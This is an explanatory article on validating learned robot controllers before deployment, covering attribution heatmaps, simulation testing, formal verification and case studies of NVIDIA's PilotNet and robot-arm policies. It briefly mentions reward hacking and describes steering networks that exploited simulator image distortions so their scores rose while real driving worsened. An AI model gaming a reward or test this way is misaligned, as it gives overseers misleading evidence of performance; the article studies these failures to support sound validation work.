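# Attribution methods for validating learned robot controllers before deployment

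## What attribution computes, and the two other ways to check a controller

Input attribution methods estimate how much each input to a machine-learned system contributed to a particular output. In robotics, the inputs may be regions of a camera image, joint angles or the words of an instruction, and the output is an action, such as a steering angle or a braking force. Engineers use attribution before deploying a robot to find out whether it acts on the right information. For example, a warehouse robot that stops for people may be responding to the orange vests that everyone wore in the training footage. Engineers call such a cue a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right action in training but isn't the reason the action is right. Researchers first developed several attribution methods to explain classifiers, which sort images or texts into categories, and later adapted them to systems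 that act (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*).

Engineers can also check a controller more directly, through simulation testing or formal verification. In simulation testing, they run the controller in many simulated situations, chosen at random or by searching for failures. In formal verification, they try to prove mathematically that it meets a stated requirement for every input in a given set. The three kinds of check can give different results for the same fault, as an example small enough to work by hand shows.

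### Learned controllers and average scores

A learned controller, or policy, maps a robot's inputs to actions. Engineers train it, usually as a neural network, instead of writing its rules themselves. Saulières describes the standard setting, in which the controller receives a description of the situation at each time step and chooses an action, which leads to a new situation. A deterministic policy gives one action for each situation, while a stochastic policy gives a probability for each possible action. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure adjusts the network to maximize the total reward it collects over a whole run. In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations, often by a human operator.

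The usual evidence of success is an average, either the share of trials in which the robot did its task or the mean error on recorded data. Tobin explains in *Lecture 10* of the course Full Stack Deep Learning that such a figure carries over to deployment only in expectation, and only if the test data and deployment data come from the same distribution. For robots, the two distributions often differ. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) list known weaknesses of learned policies, including poor behaviour in situations unlike the training data and vulnerability to inputs altered by an adversary. They add that training on rewards can produce reward hacking, in which the policy scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

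Consider a robot that moves straight towards an obstacle. Its controller has two inputs, the speed *v* in metres per second and the distance *d* to the obstacle in metres. Its output is a braking force:

$$b = \max(0,\; v - 0.5d)$$

The robot brakes harder the faster it goes and the closer it gets, and it does not brake while *v* is less than half of *d*. Real controllers may have many thousands of inputs, but the formula is already the smallest kind of neural network. It takes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called a ReLU that large networks repeat many times.

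Suppose training produces a faulty copy that follows the same formula, except that it never brakes when *d* is below 0.2. The two controllers agree on 95% of the range from 0 to 4 metres. They would agree even more often on a log of ordinary driving, because a robot that drives well seldom comes within 20 centimetres of anything. The copy would therefore get an excellent average score despite failing to brake at the distances where braking is most urgent.

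### Gradients, paths and baselines

The simplest attribution is the plain gradient. For a controller output *f* and an input *x* with components $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the score of component *i* is the slope of the output in that direction:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

If the robot has several outputs, the engineer picks one to explain, such as the torque at one joint. For a camera image, engineers draw the scores over the original as a heatmap, also called a saliency map. At *d* = 2 and *v* = 2, the braking robot has *b* = 1, and the gradient is 1 for speed and −0.5 for distance, so a small increase in speed increases braking and a small increase in distance reduces it.

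The plain gradient fails wherever the function is flat. At *d* = 4 and *v* = 1 the robot does not brake, and small changes to either input leave the output at zero. Both scores are therefore zero, even though the large distance is much of the reason the robot is not braking. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a formal requirement, called sensitivity, that addresses this defect. If two inputs differ in one component and give different outputs, that component must receive a nonzero score. Their counterexample to the gradient is the function 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and stays there. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although moving *x* from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

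Comparing two inputs requires a second input to compare with. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore define attribution relative to a baseline *x′*, a reference input that stands for the absence of whatever might have caused the output. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

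In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral. For continuous functions, the scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), a property called completeness, so each score is a share of the change in the output.

For the braking robot at *d* = 2 and *v* = 2, the baseline can be a robot standing still four metres away (*d* = 4, *v* = 0). At a fraction α of the way along the line from the baseline, *d* = 4 − 2α and *v* = 2α, so *v* − 0.5*d* = 3α − 2. This is negative for the first two thirds of the line, where the output is flat and contributes nothing. Over the last third, the gradient is 1 for speed and −0.5 for distance. Speed's share is therefore 2 × 1 × 1/3 = 2/3, and distance's share is (−2) × (−0.5) × 1/3 = 1/3. The two shares add up to the braking force of 1.

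The scores change if the baseline is a robot standing still with its bumper against the obstacle, at *d* = 0 and *v* = 0. *v* − 0.5*d* is then positive along the whole line, so speed receives 2 and distance receives −1. Both results are correct, because two metres of clearance is a reason to brake compared with a robot parked far away, but a reason to brake less compared with one touching the obstacle. An engineer who reads the scores without the baseline could conclude either that distance pushes this controller towards braking or that it pushes it away from braking.

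Choosing a baseline is harder for a robot than for a classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero and contains no signal at all, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. Both baselines above give zero braking, so the first criterion does not help choose between them. The second does not clearly settle the choice either, because a distance sensor has no reading that means "no information". Zero means contact, and the maximum means open space. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that many gradient implementations use the all-zeros input as the baseline. Here that default would select the case where the bumper is against the obstacle, without alerting the user.

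### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a payoff among players. For attribution, the players are the inputs. The engineer starts from the baseline, switches the inputs one after another to their actual values, and records how much the output changes at each switch. The score of an input is its average change over all possible orders. If *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, and *u*(*S*) is the output when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values, the formula is

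$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big]$$

Two inputs can be switched in only two orders. From the far-away baseline, switching speed alone gives *d* = 4, *v* = 2, and switching distance alone gives *d* = 2, *v* = 0. The controller doesn't brake in either case. Whichever input is switched second therefore adds the full braking force of 1, so each input scores 1/2. Integrated gradients gave 2/3 and 1/3 for the same controller, input and baseline.

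Neither way of dividing the credit is a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example, the function min($x_1$, $x_2$) with a baseline of zeros and an input of $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller number everywhere on the straight line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley value gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result to the other "somewhat subjective".

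Averaging over orders has a clear advantage when inputs duplicate each other. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo give the example of an output that is 1 if either of two inputs is 1. When both are 1, changing either one alone has no effect, so a method that only changes one input at a time credits neither. The Shapley value, which averages over orders, gives each input half the credit. Much the same problem arises when a robot has two cameras pointed at the same obstacle.

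This method requires a lot of computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, which have too many possible orders to enumerate, so users sample some orders or group pixels into regions. The method also feeds the network mixtures of baseline and actual input, which may resemble nothing in its training data. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to fill in the missing inputs: using a single reference, as here, averaging over many reference values, or averaging over only those values that are plausible given the inputs already in place. The two kinds of average agree only if the inputs are statistically independent. On a robot they rarely are, since a robot usually moves slowly when it is close to an obstacle.

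### The faulty copy under attribution

We can now apply all the methods at the same point, *d* = 2, *v* = 2, to the controller that stops braking below 0.2 metres.

| Method and baseline | Correct controller (speed, distance) | Faulty copy (speed, distance) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1, −0.5 | 1, −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from *d* = 4, *v* = 0 | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Shapley value from *d* = 4, *v* = 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
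| Integrated gradients from *d* = 0, *v* = 0 | 2, −1 | 1.8, −0.9 |
| Shapley value from *d* = 0, *v* = 0 | 3/2, −1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

In the first three rows the two controllers are indistinguishable, because an attribution depends only on the points at which the method evaluates the controller, and from the far-away baseline all of those points are at distances of two metres or more. The fault shows up from the other baseline because the calculation then happens to include short distances. The Shapley value changes most because one of the mixed inputs it evaluates combines full speed with zero distance.

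Even in the fourth row, an engineer would need some luck to notice a problem. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the scores add up to the change in output, and to use more steps if they do not. Here the scores add up to 0.9 when the change is 1. Using more steps does not close the gap, because completeness assumes a continuous function and the copy's output jumps at 0.2 metres. A persistent gap is therefore a useful warning. But a network built from ReLUs is continuous, and would have a very steep slope in place of the jump. Its scores would be about 1.8 and −0.8, which add up to 1, so an engineer would see nothing wrong without the correct controller's scores for comparison.

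Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and they ask authors to report the baseline and the other choices with the heatmap. They cite a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

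Engineers therefore also ask about faithfulness, the degree to which the scores reflect what drives the controller. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes for students of language models, recommends an intervention test, which changes a high-scoring input and checks whether the output changes accordingly. If attribution picks out "France" in a question about its capital, replacing the word with "Italy" should change the answer to "Rome". The results of such tests need not match attribution scores in size. For the braking robot, moving the obstacle back to four metres removes all the braking force, and so does reducing the speed to zero. Each effect is 1, so the two add up to 2, whereas a complete attribution from the far-away baseline must add up to 1.

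### Simulation testing

A simulation test needs a safety requirement, a precise statement of what the controller or the robot must always or never do. For the braking robot, suppose the requirement is that *b* is at least 0.5 whenever *d* is at most 1 and *v* is at least 1. The tester needs no access to the controller's internals. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews such methods. The Stanford AI Lab sorts them by whether the tester wants to find any failure, find the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure.

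Random tests give an estimate of that probability, and a clean record gives an upper bound on it. If the controller fails in a fraction *p* of situations, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, so clean a record would have turned up less than one time in twenty. The bound tightens slowly. To show a rate below one in a million, the tester needs about three million clean runs.

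If the speed is 2 and *d* is drawn at random between 0 and 4, one draw in twenty lands in the faulty region, where the copy returns 0 and violates the requirement. The chance of missing the region 59 times in a row is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%, so 59 tests have a 95% chance of exposing a fault that the first three rows of the table do not show. If the faulty region were only two millimetres wide, the same confidence would take about 6,000 tests. Finding the fault would also take far more tests if the distances were drawn to match ordinary driving, which has few close approaches, and the 3/*n* bound would then hold only for ordinary driving.

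A directed search, which researchers call falsification, may find a failure sooner. Many searches measure the margin by which the controller meets the requirement and move towards inputs where that margin is smaller. On the faulty copy, this can lead the search away from the fault. In the region where the formula works, the braking force falls as the distance grows, so the margin is smallest at *d* = 1, and a search that starts at 0.6 metres moves in that direction. A search that also tries extreme values finds the fault at once, at *d* = 0. Manganaris and colleagues stress that a search that finds no failure does not guarantee that the controller is correct. Nor does it provide a bound on the failure rate, as random tests that find no failures do.

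### Formal verification

Formal verification covers every input in a stated set, including those that no tester thought of. The result is either a proof that the requirement holds for all of them or a counterexample, a specific input for which it fails. Engineers first write the requirement in a formal language. In the temporal logic that Manganaris and colleagues describe, with a box for "at all times", the braking requirement reads

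$$\Box\,\big((d \le 1 \wedge v \ge 1) \Rightarrow b \ge 0.5\big)$$

For the correct controller, the proof takes one line. If *v* is at least 1 and *d* is at most 1, then *v* − 0.5*d* is at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and so is *b*. For the faulty copy, a verifier returns a counterexample without anyone having to guess where the fault is or how large it is. One example is *d* = 0.1, *v* = 1, where the robot should brake but the output is 0.

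Verifiers for neural networks often use a mechanical version of the same argument. They start with a range for each input and compute, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain the output. These ranges can be too wide. Suppose a network computes the same braking force in a roundabout way, as (*v* − *d*) + 0.5*d*. With *v* between 1 and 2 and *d* between 0 and 1, both parts are at least 0, so the verifier can guarantee only that *b* is at least 0. The requirement is true, but this calculation does not prove it. Cutting the range of *d* into ten slices raises the guaranteed minimum to 0.45 but takes ten times the work. In a large network the errors compound from layer to layer, and a verifier may run out of time before reaching a result.

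A proof also covers only the cases that the requirement covers. The requirement applies only up to one metre, so if the copy's fault lay between 1.5 and 1.6 metres, the verifier would correctly prove that the copy meets the requirement.

### From single outputs to whole runs

The checks so far have been open loop, meaning that they examine single outputs on fixed inputs. A closed-loop check tests rollouts, which are complete runs of the controller in its environment, where each action changes what the robot senses next. Even the correct braking controller can crash in a rollout. If each unit of braking force reduces the speed by 1 metre per second every second, and the robot starts at *d* = 2, *v* = 2, it brakes from the first moment, but the force eases off as the speed falls, and the robot hits the obstacle after about 1.6 seconds at 0.64 metres per second. The faulty copy, which coasts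 the last 20 centimetres, hits it at 0.83 metres per second. With brakes twice as strong, the correct controller slows the robot smoothly from the same start and the robot never touches the obstacle. The controller's formula, its attributions at any given input and the proof of its requirement are the same for both brake strengths.

Whether the robot can hit a bystander or anything else therefore depends on the controller, the brakes and the motion together. Simulation includes all three, provided that the simulated brakes behave like the real ones. To prove that the robot never hits anything, engineers use reachability analysis. They compute a set that contains every state the robot could enter from a given set of initial states, and show that this set contains no collisions. They can also work backwards from the collisions to find the initial states from which a crash is possible.

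Reachability proofs require more than proofs about single outputs. Manganaris and colleagues report that methods that push sets of states forward through the network and the physics need highly accurate, deterministic models of the robot, and that researchers have mostly demonstrated them on small simulated tasks with quadrotors or simplified cars. A classical alternative divides the state space into a grid, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables describing the robot.

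*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues that MIT Press scheduled for November 2026, treats explanation as one of several validation techniques. It begins with searching for failures and estimating their probability, then turns to reachability, explainability and runtime monitoring, which means watching the system for trouble while it operates. Stanford University's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* follows a similar order, beginning with sampling and ending with formal methods.

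That order is useful in practice because a test or a verifier can show that the braking copy fails at *d* = 0.1 and *v* = 2 but not why, and attribution can help find the reason if the engineer chooses the baseline with the failure in mind. If the baseline is the robot parked four metres away, both inputs have a Shapley value of zero, since the copy does not brake at any of the four combinations of distance and speed. A better baseline is a nearby case in which the controller works, such as *d* = 0.3 at the same speed, where the braking force is 1.85. The Shapley values then attribute the entire loss of 1.85 to distance. An engineer could see this without calculation when there are only two inputs, but for a camera image with many thousands of pixels, the same comparison can narrow the search for the cause to part of the image.

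## A steering network for a car: testing a heatmap by shifting pixels

PilotNet is a neural network that NVIDIA trained to steer a car using images from one front-facing camera. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car* (2017), Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues describe a heatmap method for the network and an experiment to check the heatmaps.

Each training example paired a single video frame with the human driver's steering command at that moment. The network outputs the inverse turning radius, 1/*r*, which is zero on a straight road and 0.02 per metre on a curve with a radius of 50 metres. Recordings of good driving contain few examples of recovering from a mistake, so the engineers added images warped to look as if the car had drifted sideways or turned away from the road, each with a command that would steer it back.

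A fixed first layer normalizes the image, and five convolutional layers follow. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers (activations) that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. The first three convolutional layers use 5-by-5 filters and move them two steps at a time, so each layer roughly halves the height and width. The last two use 3-by-3 filters and move them one step at a time. Three fully connected layers then combine all the numbers in the final maps into one steering command.

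### From activations to a heatmap

The method uses only the activations that the network has already computed in order to steer:

1. Average all the feature maps in each convolutional layer, which leaves one map per layer.
2. Scale the deepest averaged map up to the size of the map from the layer before it, by spreading each number over the patch that the filter covered.
3. Multiply the two maps position by position.
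4. Scale up the product and multiply again, layer by layer, until the map is as large as the image. Then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose one row of the deepest map contains 0 and 3, and the matching row of the layer before it contains 5, 1, 0 and 2. If scaling up repeats each entry, the deep row becomes 0, 0, 3, 3, and multiplying the two rows entry by entry gives 0, 0, 0, 6. The 5, the strongest response in the earlier row, disappears because the deepest map has no activation there. The idea is that deep maps contain mostly relevant information at a coarse resolution, while shallow maps contain fine detail, much of it irrelevant.

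Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, had already analysed the method mathematically. They proved that the score of a pixel with value *x* is

$$s = c\,x \sum_{P} \prod_{e \in P} a_e$$

where *c* is a constant, the sum runs over all paths *P* from the pixel to the last convolutional layer, and the product multiplies the activations *a* along each path. Their formula for the pixel's actual contribution to that layer has the same form, but it also includes the network's weights and biases. They argue that the difference is small when the filters are small. Still, a weight can be negative, in which case a strong activation holds back the next layer, and the heatmap counts it as a contribution all the same.

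The formula omits the fully connected layers, so an engineer could replace them with layers that always steer straight ahead without changing the heatmap. The heatmap therefore explains the steering only to the extent that training has made the last convolutional layer represent features that the steering depends on. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) modifies the method for a self-driving wheelchair so that the fully connected layers affect the heatmap. In one scene, the change narrowed the highlighted area from a whole shelf to its upper part.

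But the method is fast. In *VisualBackProp*, Bojarski and colleagues measured 2.0 milliseconds per image, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method that works backward through the network, dividing the output among the units in each layer. NVIDIA could therefore show the heatmap live on a monitor in the test car.

The highlighted regions looked sensible. On a marked road, they included the lane lines and the bases of other cars, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On roads without markings, they included parked cars or the grass at the edge. In one frame, the heatmap highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, though Bojarski and colleagues believed no such vehicle had appeared in the training data.

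### Shifting the highlighted pixels

To check whether these regions control the steering, the NVIDIA team divided each test image into two parts. The first contained every pixel that scored above a threshold, plus a 30-pixel margin around those pixels, and the second contained the rest, the background. The team shifted the first part sideways while the background stayed in place, then did the reverse, and finally shifted the whole image.

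Shifting the highlighted part changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. Shifting the whole image is a good comparison because it roughly reproduces what the camera records when the car points away from the road, and the network's training included correcting for that.

The 30-pixel margin makes the test coarser than it may seem. The team chose it by trial to allow for the area of the image that affects each number in the deeper layers. The filter sizes imply that each number in the last convolutional layer depends on a patch of 61 by 61 pixels, which extends 30 pixels on either side of its centre. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the input size of early versions as 209 by 65 pixels. At that size, a single highlighted pixel with its margin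 would be almost as tall as the image. The test could then distinguish the left of the scene from the right, but could hardly distinguish a lane line from the road next to it. Shifting randomly chosen regions of the same total area would have been a useful control, but the 2017 paper does not report doing this.

The experiment is still good evidence that, on the images tested, the highlighted regions and their surroundings contain most of what drives the steering. It does not show that the steering is safe. A network that always steered half a metre too far to the left could also pass, because the test measures changes in steering, not whether the car stays in its lane. The results also do not carry over to rare scenes absent from the test images. Formal verification could strengthen the background half of the test by proving that no change to the background within a stated range alters the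 steering by more than a set amount, though only for one image at a time.

### Masking one region at a time

Because the NVIDIA team moved all the highlighted regions together, a few of them could have produced the whole effect while the rest had no effect. Kim and Canny tested regions separately in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017). Their steering network contains an attention layer, which assigns a weight to each of 200 positions in the image and multiplies the features there by that weight. The weights form a heatmap that the network uses to calculate steering. Adding the layer had little effect on steering accuracy. On recordings from Comma.ai, the mean error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, compared with 2.54 for a network like PilotNet.

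Kim and Canny grouped the highly weighted positions into regions, blacked out one region at a time, and measured how much worse the network predicted the human driver's steering. They discarded the regions that made no difference, which were 62% of all regions on the Comma.ai recordings and 58% on a set of highway recordings from a Hyundai research centre at Berkeley.

They had expected some of this, because the attention layer has to pass on anything that might matter, such as foliage where road signs often stand, and leave later layers to discard what is irrelevant. A high weight therefore means that information from a region was available to the rest of the network, not that it affected the steering.

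The shares depend on the test. If the left and right lane lines are each enough to steer by, blacking out either one may change nothing, and the filter would discard both. The Shapley value addresses this problem of duplicate inputs. The filter may also keep a region that doesn't affect steering, because the network may react to the black patch itself. All of these tests were open loop, using recorded driving.

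### Failures on the road and in simulation

PilotNet drove real cars, and two of its failures show what a sensible-looking heatmap can miss. For a demonstration at the January 2017 Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, the team trained the network partly on recordings of the course. Shortly before the opening, someone changed the fencing and banners around the course, and the car no longer stayed in its lane. Retraining on site, with different lighting and objects at the edge of the track, fixed the problem.

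The fence probably served as a cue to where the track ended, much as parked cars and grass did in the published heatmaps, which were counted as successes. A heatmap can show that the steering depends on such an object, but not whether the object will still be there next week, so engineers have to find that out some other way. In this case, deliberately changing the banners would have been an easy intervention test.

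The second failure began in simulation. Bojarski and colleagues describe a simulator that replays real recordings and lets the network steer. When the simulated car leaves the recorded path, the software warps the camera image to match the new position. It treats the world as flat, which distorts lampposts and other upright objects. In mid-2019 the networks' scores in this simulator kept rising while their driving on real roads became less stable.

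The tests accidentally included recordings of lane changes, and networks trained only to stay in their lane followed them perfectly. The engineers concluded from this that the networks were using the distortions, which reveal how far the simulated car is from the path the human drove, instead of the road. The training images contained the same distortions, so this shortcut worked in training and in simulation but not on a real road.

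The team measured the effect by driving the same highway twice, once close to the left edge of the lane and once close to the right, and running the network in simulation on both recordings. A network that steers by the road should drive in the same position both times. The score is the shift in the network's position divided by the shift in the human's. If the human drove one metre to either side of the centre and the network half a metre, the score is 50%. Networks trained to copy the human's path often scored above 50%. After the team trained them on lane centres marked by human labellers instead, scores fell below 5% and the cars drove well on the road.

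The team doesn't mention heatmaps in its account of how it found this fault, although the same report recommends them for detecting hidden bugs. Heatmaps might not have helped much, because they show where a network gets its information but not which property of those pixels it uses. The networks could exploit distortions too subtle for people to see, even in artificial images of a completely flat world. If such a distortion lies on the lane line, a heatmap that highlights the lane line looks correct.

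### Heatmaps alongside driving and flight trials

If heatmaps are to help engineers choose a controller, networks with better heatmaps should also drive better. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) compared four kinds of steering network on a test track while adding increasing amounts of noise to the camera image. Their own design has convolutional layers followed by only 19 control neurons with 253 connections. It is a liquid neural network, which means that each neuron's response speed varies rather than staying fixed, as Hasani (2020) explains in *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*.

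The most accurate network on recorded data was an LSTM, a standard design that carries information from one frame to the next. But it did not drive properly once the team disturbed the camera image, so accuracy on recordings did not reliably predict how well a network would drive. The team also measured how much the heatmaps changed as the noise grew and counted crashes at the same noise levels. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the small network is more robust and more interpretable than much larger ones.

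This is weak evidence that heatmaps predict driving, because there were only four kinds of network and the two measures are not independent. Noise that disturbs a network's activations tends to disturb both its steering and any heatmap computed from those activations. A stronger test would rank many networks by their heatmaps on clean images before testing them on the track.

What the heatmaps highlight does not distinguish the small network very clearly either. Hasani told AIhub in *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) that the network focuses on the curbside and the horizon, and called this behaviour "unique among artificial intelligence systems". But three years earlier, NVIDIA's heatmaps for a much larger network had also highlighted the edge of the road.

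Heatmaps can be more useful when a trial has already gone wrong. Yuxuan Chen, a student in MIT's PRIMES programme, studied steering networks that use event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full frames. The networks did well on recorded data, but heatmaps and tests in a full-size car indicated that they were predicting how the car was already moving, not how it should steer. The two are nearly the same in a recording, because the car is already turning when the human driver turns the wheel, but they differ when the network has to start the turn itself.

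For drones, the main evidence comes from test flights. In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (2023), Chahine, Hasani and colleagues trained networks on human demonstrations of flying to a target, then tested them in very different scenery. *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks*, from MIT EECS, reports that the liquid networks outperformed many alternatives in forests and cities, and when the researchers added noise, rotated the image or hid part of it. Among the conventional designs, the LSTM seems to have done best in similar flight tests, according to *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks* (2024). The LSTM had driven badly under noise, which suggests that engineers should repeat such comparisons for each robot and task.

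In *Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) later attributed driving decisions to objects such as traffic lights instead of single pixels, using a method related to integrated gradients. On two large sets of driving images, they found that the path from the baseline to the actual image strongly affected the accuracy of the attribution. They blame this on the approximations used in practice, although for the braking robot the path mattered even when the calculation was exact.

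Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, compare recurrent lane-keeping networks on measures that include validation error, with extra weight on turns, and how similar their heatmaps remain under disturbance. They report that one combination of design features gives the most accurate and most interpretable networks. But a stable heatmap isn't necessarily a good sign, because a network that steered by a reflection on the car's own bonnet could have an almost perfectly stable heatmap and would still leave the road at the first bend.

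## Robot arms that succeed while relying on irrelevant parts of the image

A steering network takes only a camera image and outputs one number, whereas a robot arm's controller usually combines images with readings of the arm's own joints and outputs a torque for every joint. *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations* (Kim and Choi, 2023) adapted attribution methods to such controllers and applied them to four tasks. In simulation, a two-joint arm reached for a target in one of four places, and seven-joint arms pushed a peg into a hole and opened a door with a hook, each from four starting positions. The fourth task used a real Baxter robot, which had to bring a block in its right hand to its left hand. The controller received no joint readings from the left arm, so only the camera could show where the left hand was.

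The controllers share a design also used in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015). Convolutional layers process the image, and a layer called a spatial softmax reduces each feature map to a single feature point, the average position of the filter's response. Fully connected layers receive only the coordinates of these points from the camera, combine them with the joint readings, and output the torques.

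### Relevance propagation with negative angles and torques

Relevance propagation, the slower alternative to NVIDIA's heatmap method, works backward from an output and divides each unit's share among the units that feed it. If $R_j$ is the relevance of unit *j*, and unit *i* has activation $x_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ij}$ to it, the main rule that Kim and Choi use is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{k} x_{k}\, w_{kj}^{+}}\, R_j$$

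where $w^{+}$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two units that contribute 3 and 1 to an output of 4 receive relevance of 3 and 1, and a unit with a negative weight receives nothing.

This rule's derivation assumes positive inputs and outputs. That suits image classifiers, whose pixel values and class scores can all be positive, but joint angles and torques vary around zero, and a negative torque turns the joint the other way. Suppose unit A contributes −4 to an elbow torque and unit B contributes +1, for a total of −3. The rule counts only positive contributions, so it assigns the whole −3 to B, even though B opposed the movement. If B alone also produces a shoulder torque of +3, its scores of −3 and +3 cancel. Both units end up with zero relevance, although together they drive both joints.

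Kim and Choi fix this by flipping the sign of a negative torque together with the signs of the weights leading to it. The elbow torque becomes 3, with contributions of 4 and −1, so A receives 3, and B keeps its 3 from the shoulder. They do the same for negative inputs. A joint angle of −0.5 with a weight of −2 contributes +1 to the next layer, but the original rule leaves it out because the weight is negative. Flipping both signs gives 0.5 × 2, which is still 1, and the rule now includes it. The scores then measure how much an input influenced the torque, but no longer in which direction.

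The torques also differ in how much they matter to the task. Turning the shoulder by 0.1 radians moves a hand one metre away by 10 centimetres, while turning a wrist 10 centimetres from the hand by the same angle moves it by one centimetre. Kim and Choi therefore use a model of the arm to calculate how far the hand would move, $\Delta p_j$, if each torque $\tau_j$ acted alone. The total relevance of an input is a weighted sum over the joints:

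$$R_i = \sum_j \alpha_j R_i^{(j)}, \qquad \alpha_j \propto \frac{\Delta p_j}{\tau_j}$$

This weighting suits reaching better than peg insertion, where a wrist torque may be crucial for lining up the peg even though it barely moves the hand.

### Camera relevance falls as the arm moves

The robot's own state consists of its joint positions and velocities and, in simulated reaching, also the position and velocity of its hand. Averaged over a run, the relevance was divided between the image and this state roughly as follows.

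| Task | Image | Robot's own state |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, simulated | 20% | 80% |
| Peg insertion, simulated | 60% | 40% |
| Door opening, simulated | 30% | 70% |
| Reaching, real Baxter | 35% | 65% |

Two other attribution methods gave similar results, but this agreement is limited evidence of faithfulness because all three methods work backwards through the same network. Kim and Choi point out that there are no true relevance values to compare the results with.

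The averages do not show how relevance changed during a run. In all four tasks, image relevance was high at the first step and then fell steeply, while the relevance of joint positions rose. Kim and Choi attribute this to the training procedure, which taught each network to follow a few precomputed trajectories. The network needs the camera at the start because the joint angles do little to identify the right trajectory. Once the arm is on its way, the angles are enough. When the experimenters moved the target during a run, the relevance of joint positions dropped at once, and that of the image and the velocities rose. Joint positions regained their relevance after several steps.

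Low image relevance late in a run could mean that the controller no longer needs the camera, or that it never learned to use it properly. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found signs that other controllers had not learned to use images properly. Lu and colleagues ran a simulated assembly task with an image-only controller, replacing its actions for ten steps at a time with those of a controller that also received the robot's state. This did little harm while the arm was moving steadily forward, but noticeable harm when it had to locate the base or fit the parts together. They argue that joint readings reduce the training error faster than images do, so the network learns too little from the images.

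Relying on the robot's state can also be a shortcut. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained a robot to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 centimetres high. It succeeded in all 30 trials at that height and in none at 72 or 90 centimetres. When they corrected the state reading for the new height, the robot succeeded in all 30 trials at both heights, so the reading had caused the failures. Testers should therefore vary the height and position of the work surface if attribution gives 80% of the relevance to the robot's state.

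### Landmarks or hidden dependence on the background

In the simulated reaching task, most feature points were on the target, but two points elsewhere in the image also had high relevance. In peg insertion, a point on top of the desk scored highly. Door opening had even more points that seemed irrelevant to the task, and they scored higher than the rest. The Baxter controller used the block and the arm, but features at the top right and bottom of the image affected it more. All the robots still completed their tasks. Kim and Choi conclude that a controller can succeed without referring to task-relevant image features, and that irrelevant features gain influence as tasks become more complex. The second conclusion is weaker because it rests on three simulated tasks and a human judgement of what is relevant.

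The controllers may contain a shortcut that will fail when the background changes, or the points may be harmless landmarks that help the network locate the arm. *EyeRobot 2.0* (2026) describes a robot with a movable gaze that sometimes looked at a pencil pouch while handling a marker, apparently using the pouch as a reference point. But the pouch had been in roughly the same direction throughout data collection, so this strategy may fail if someone moves it.

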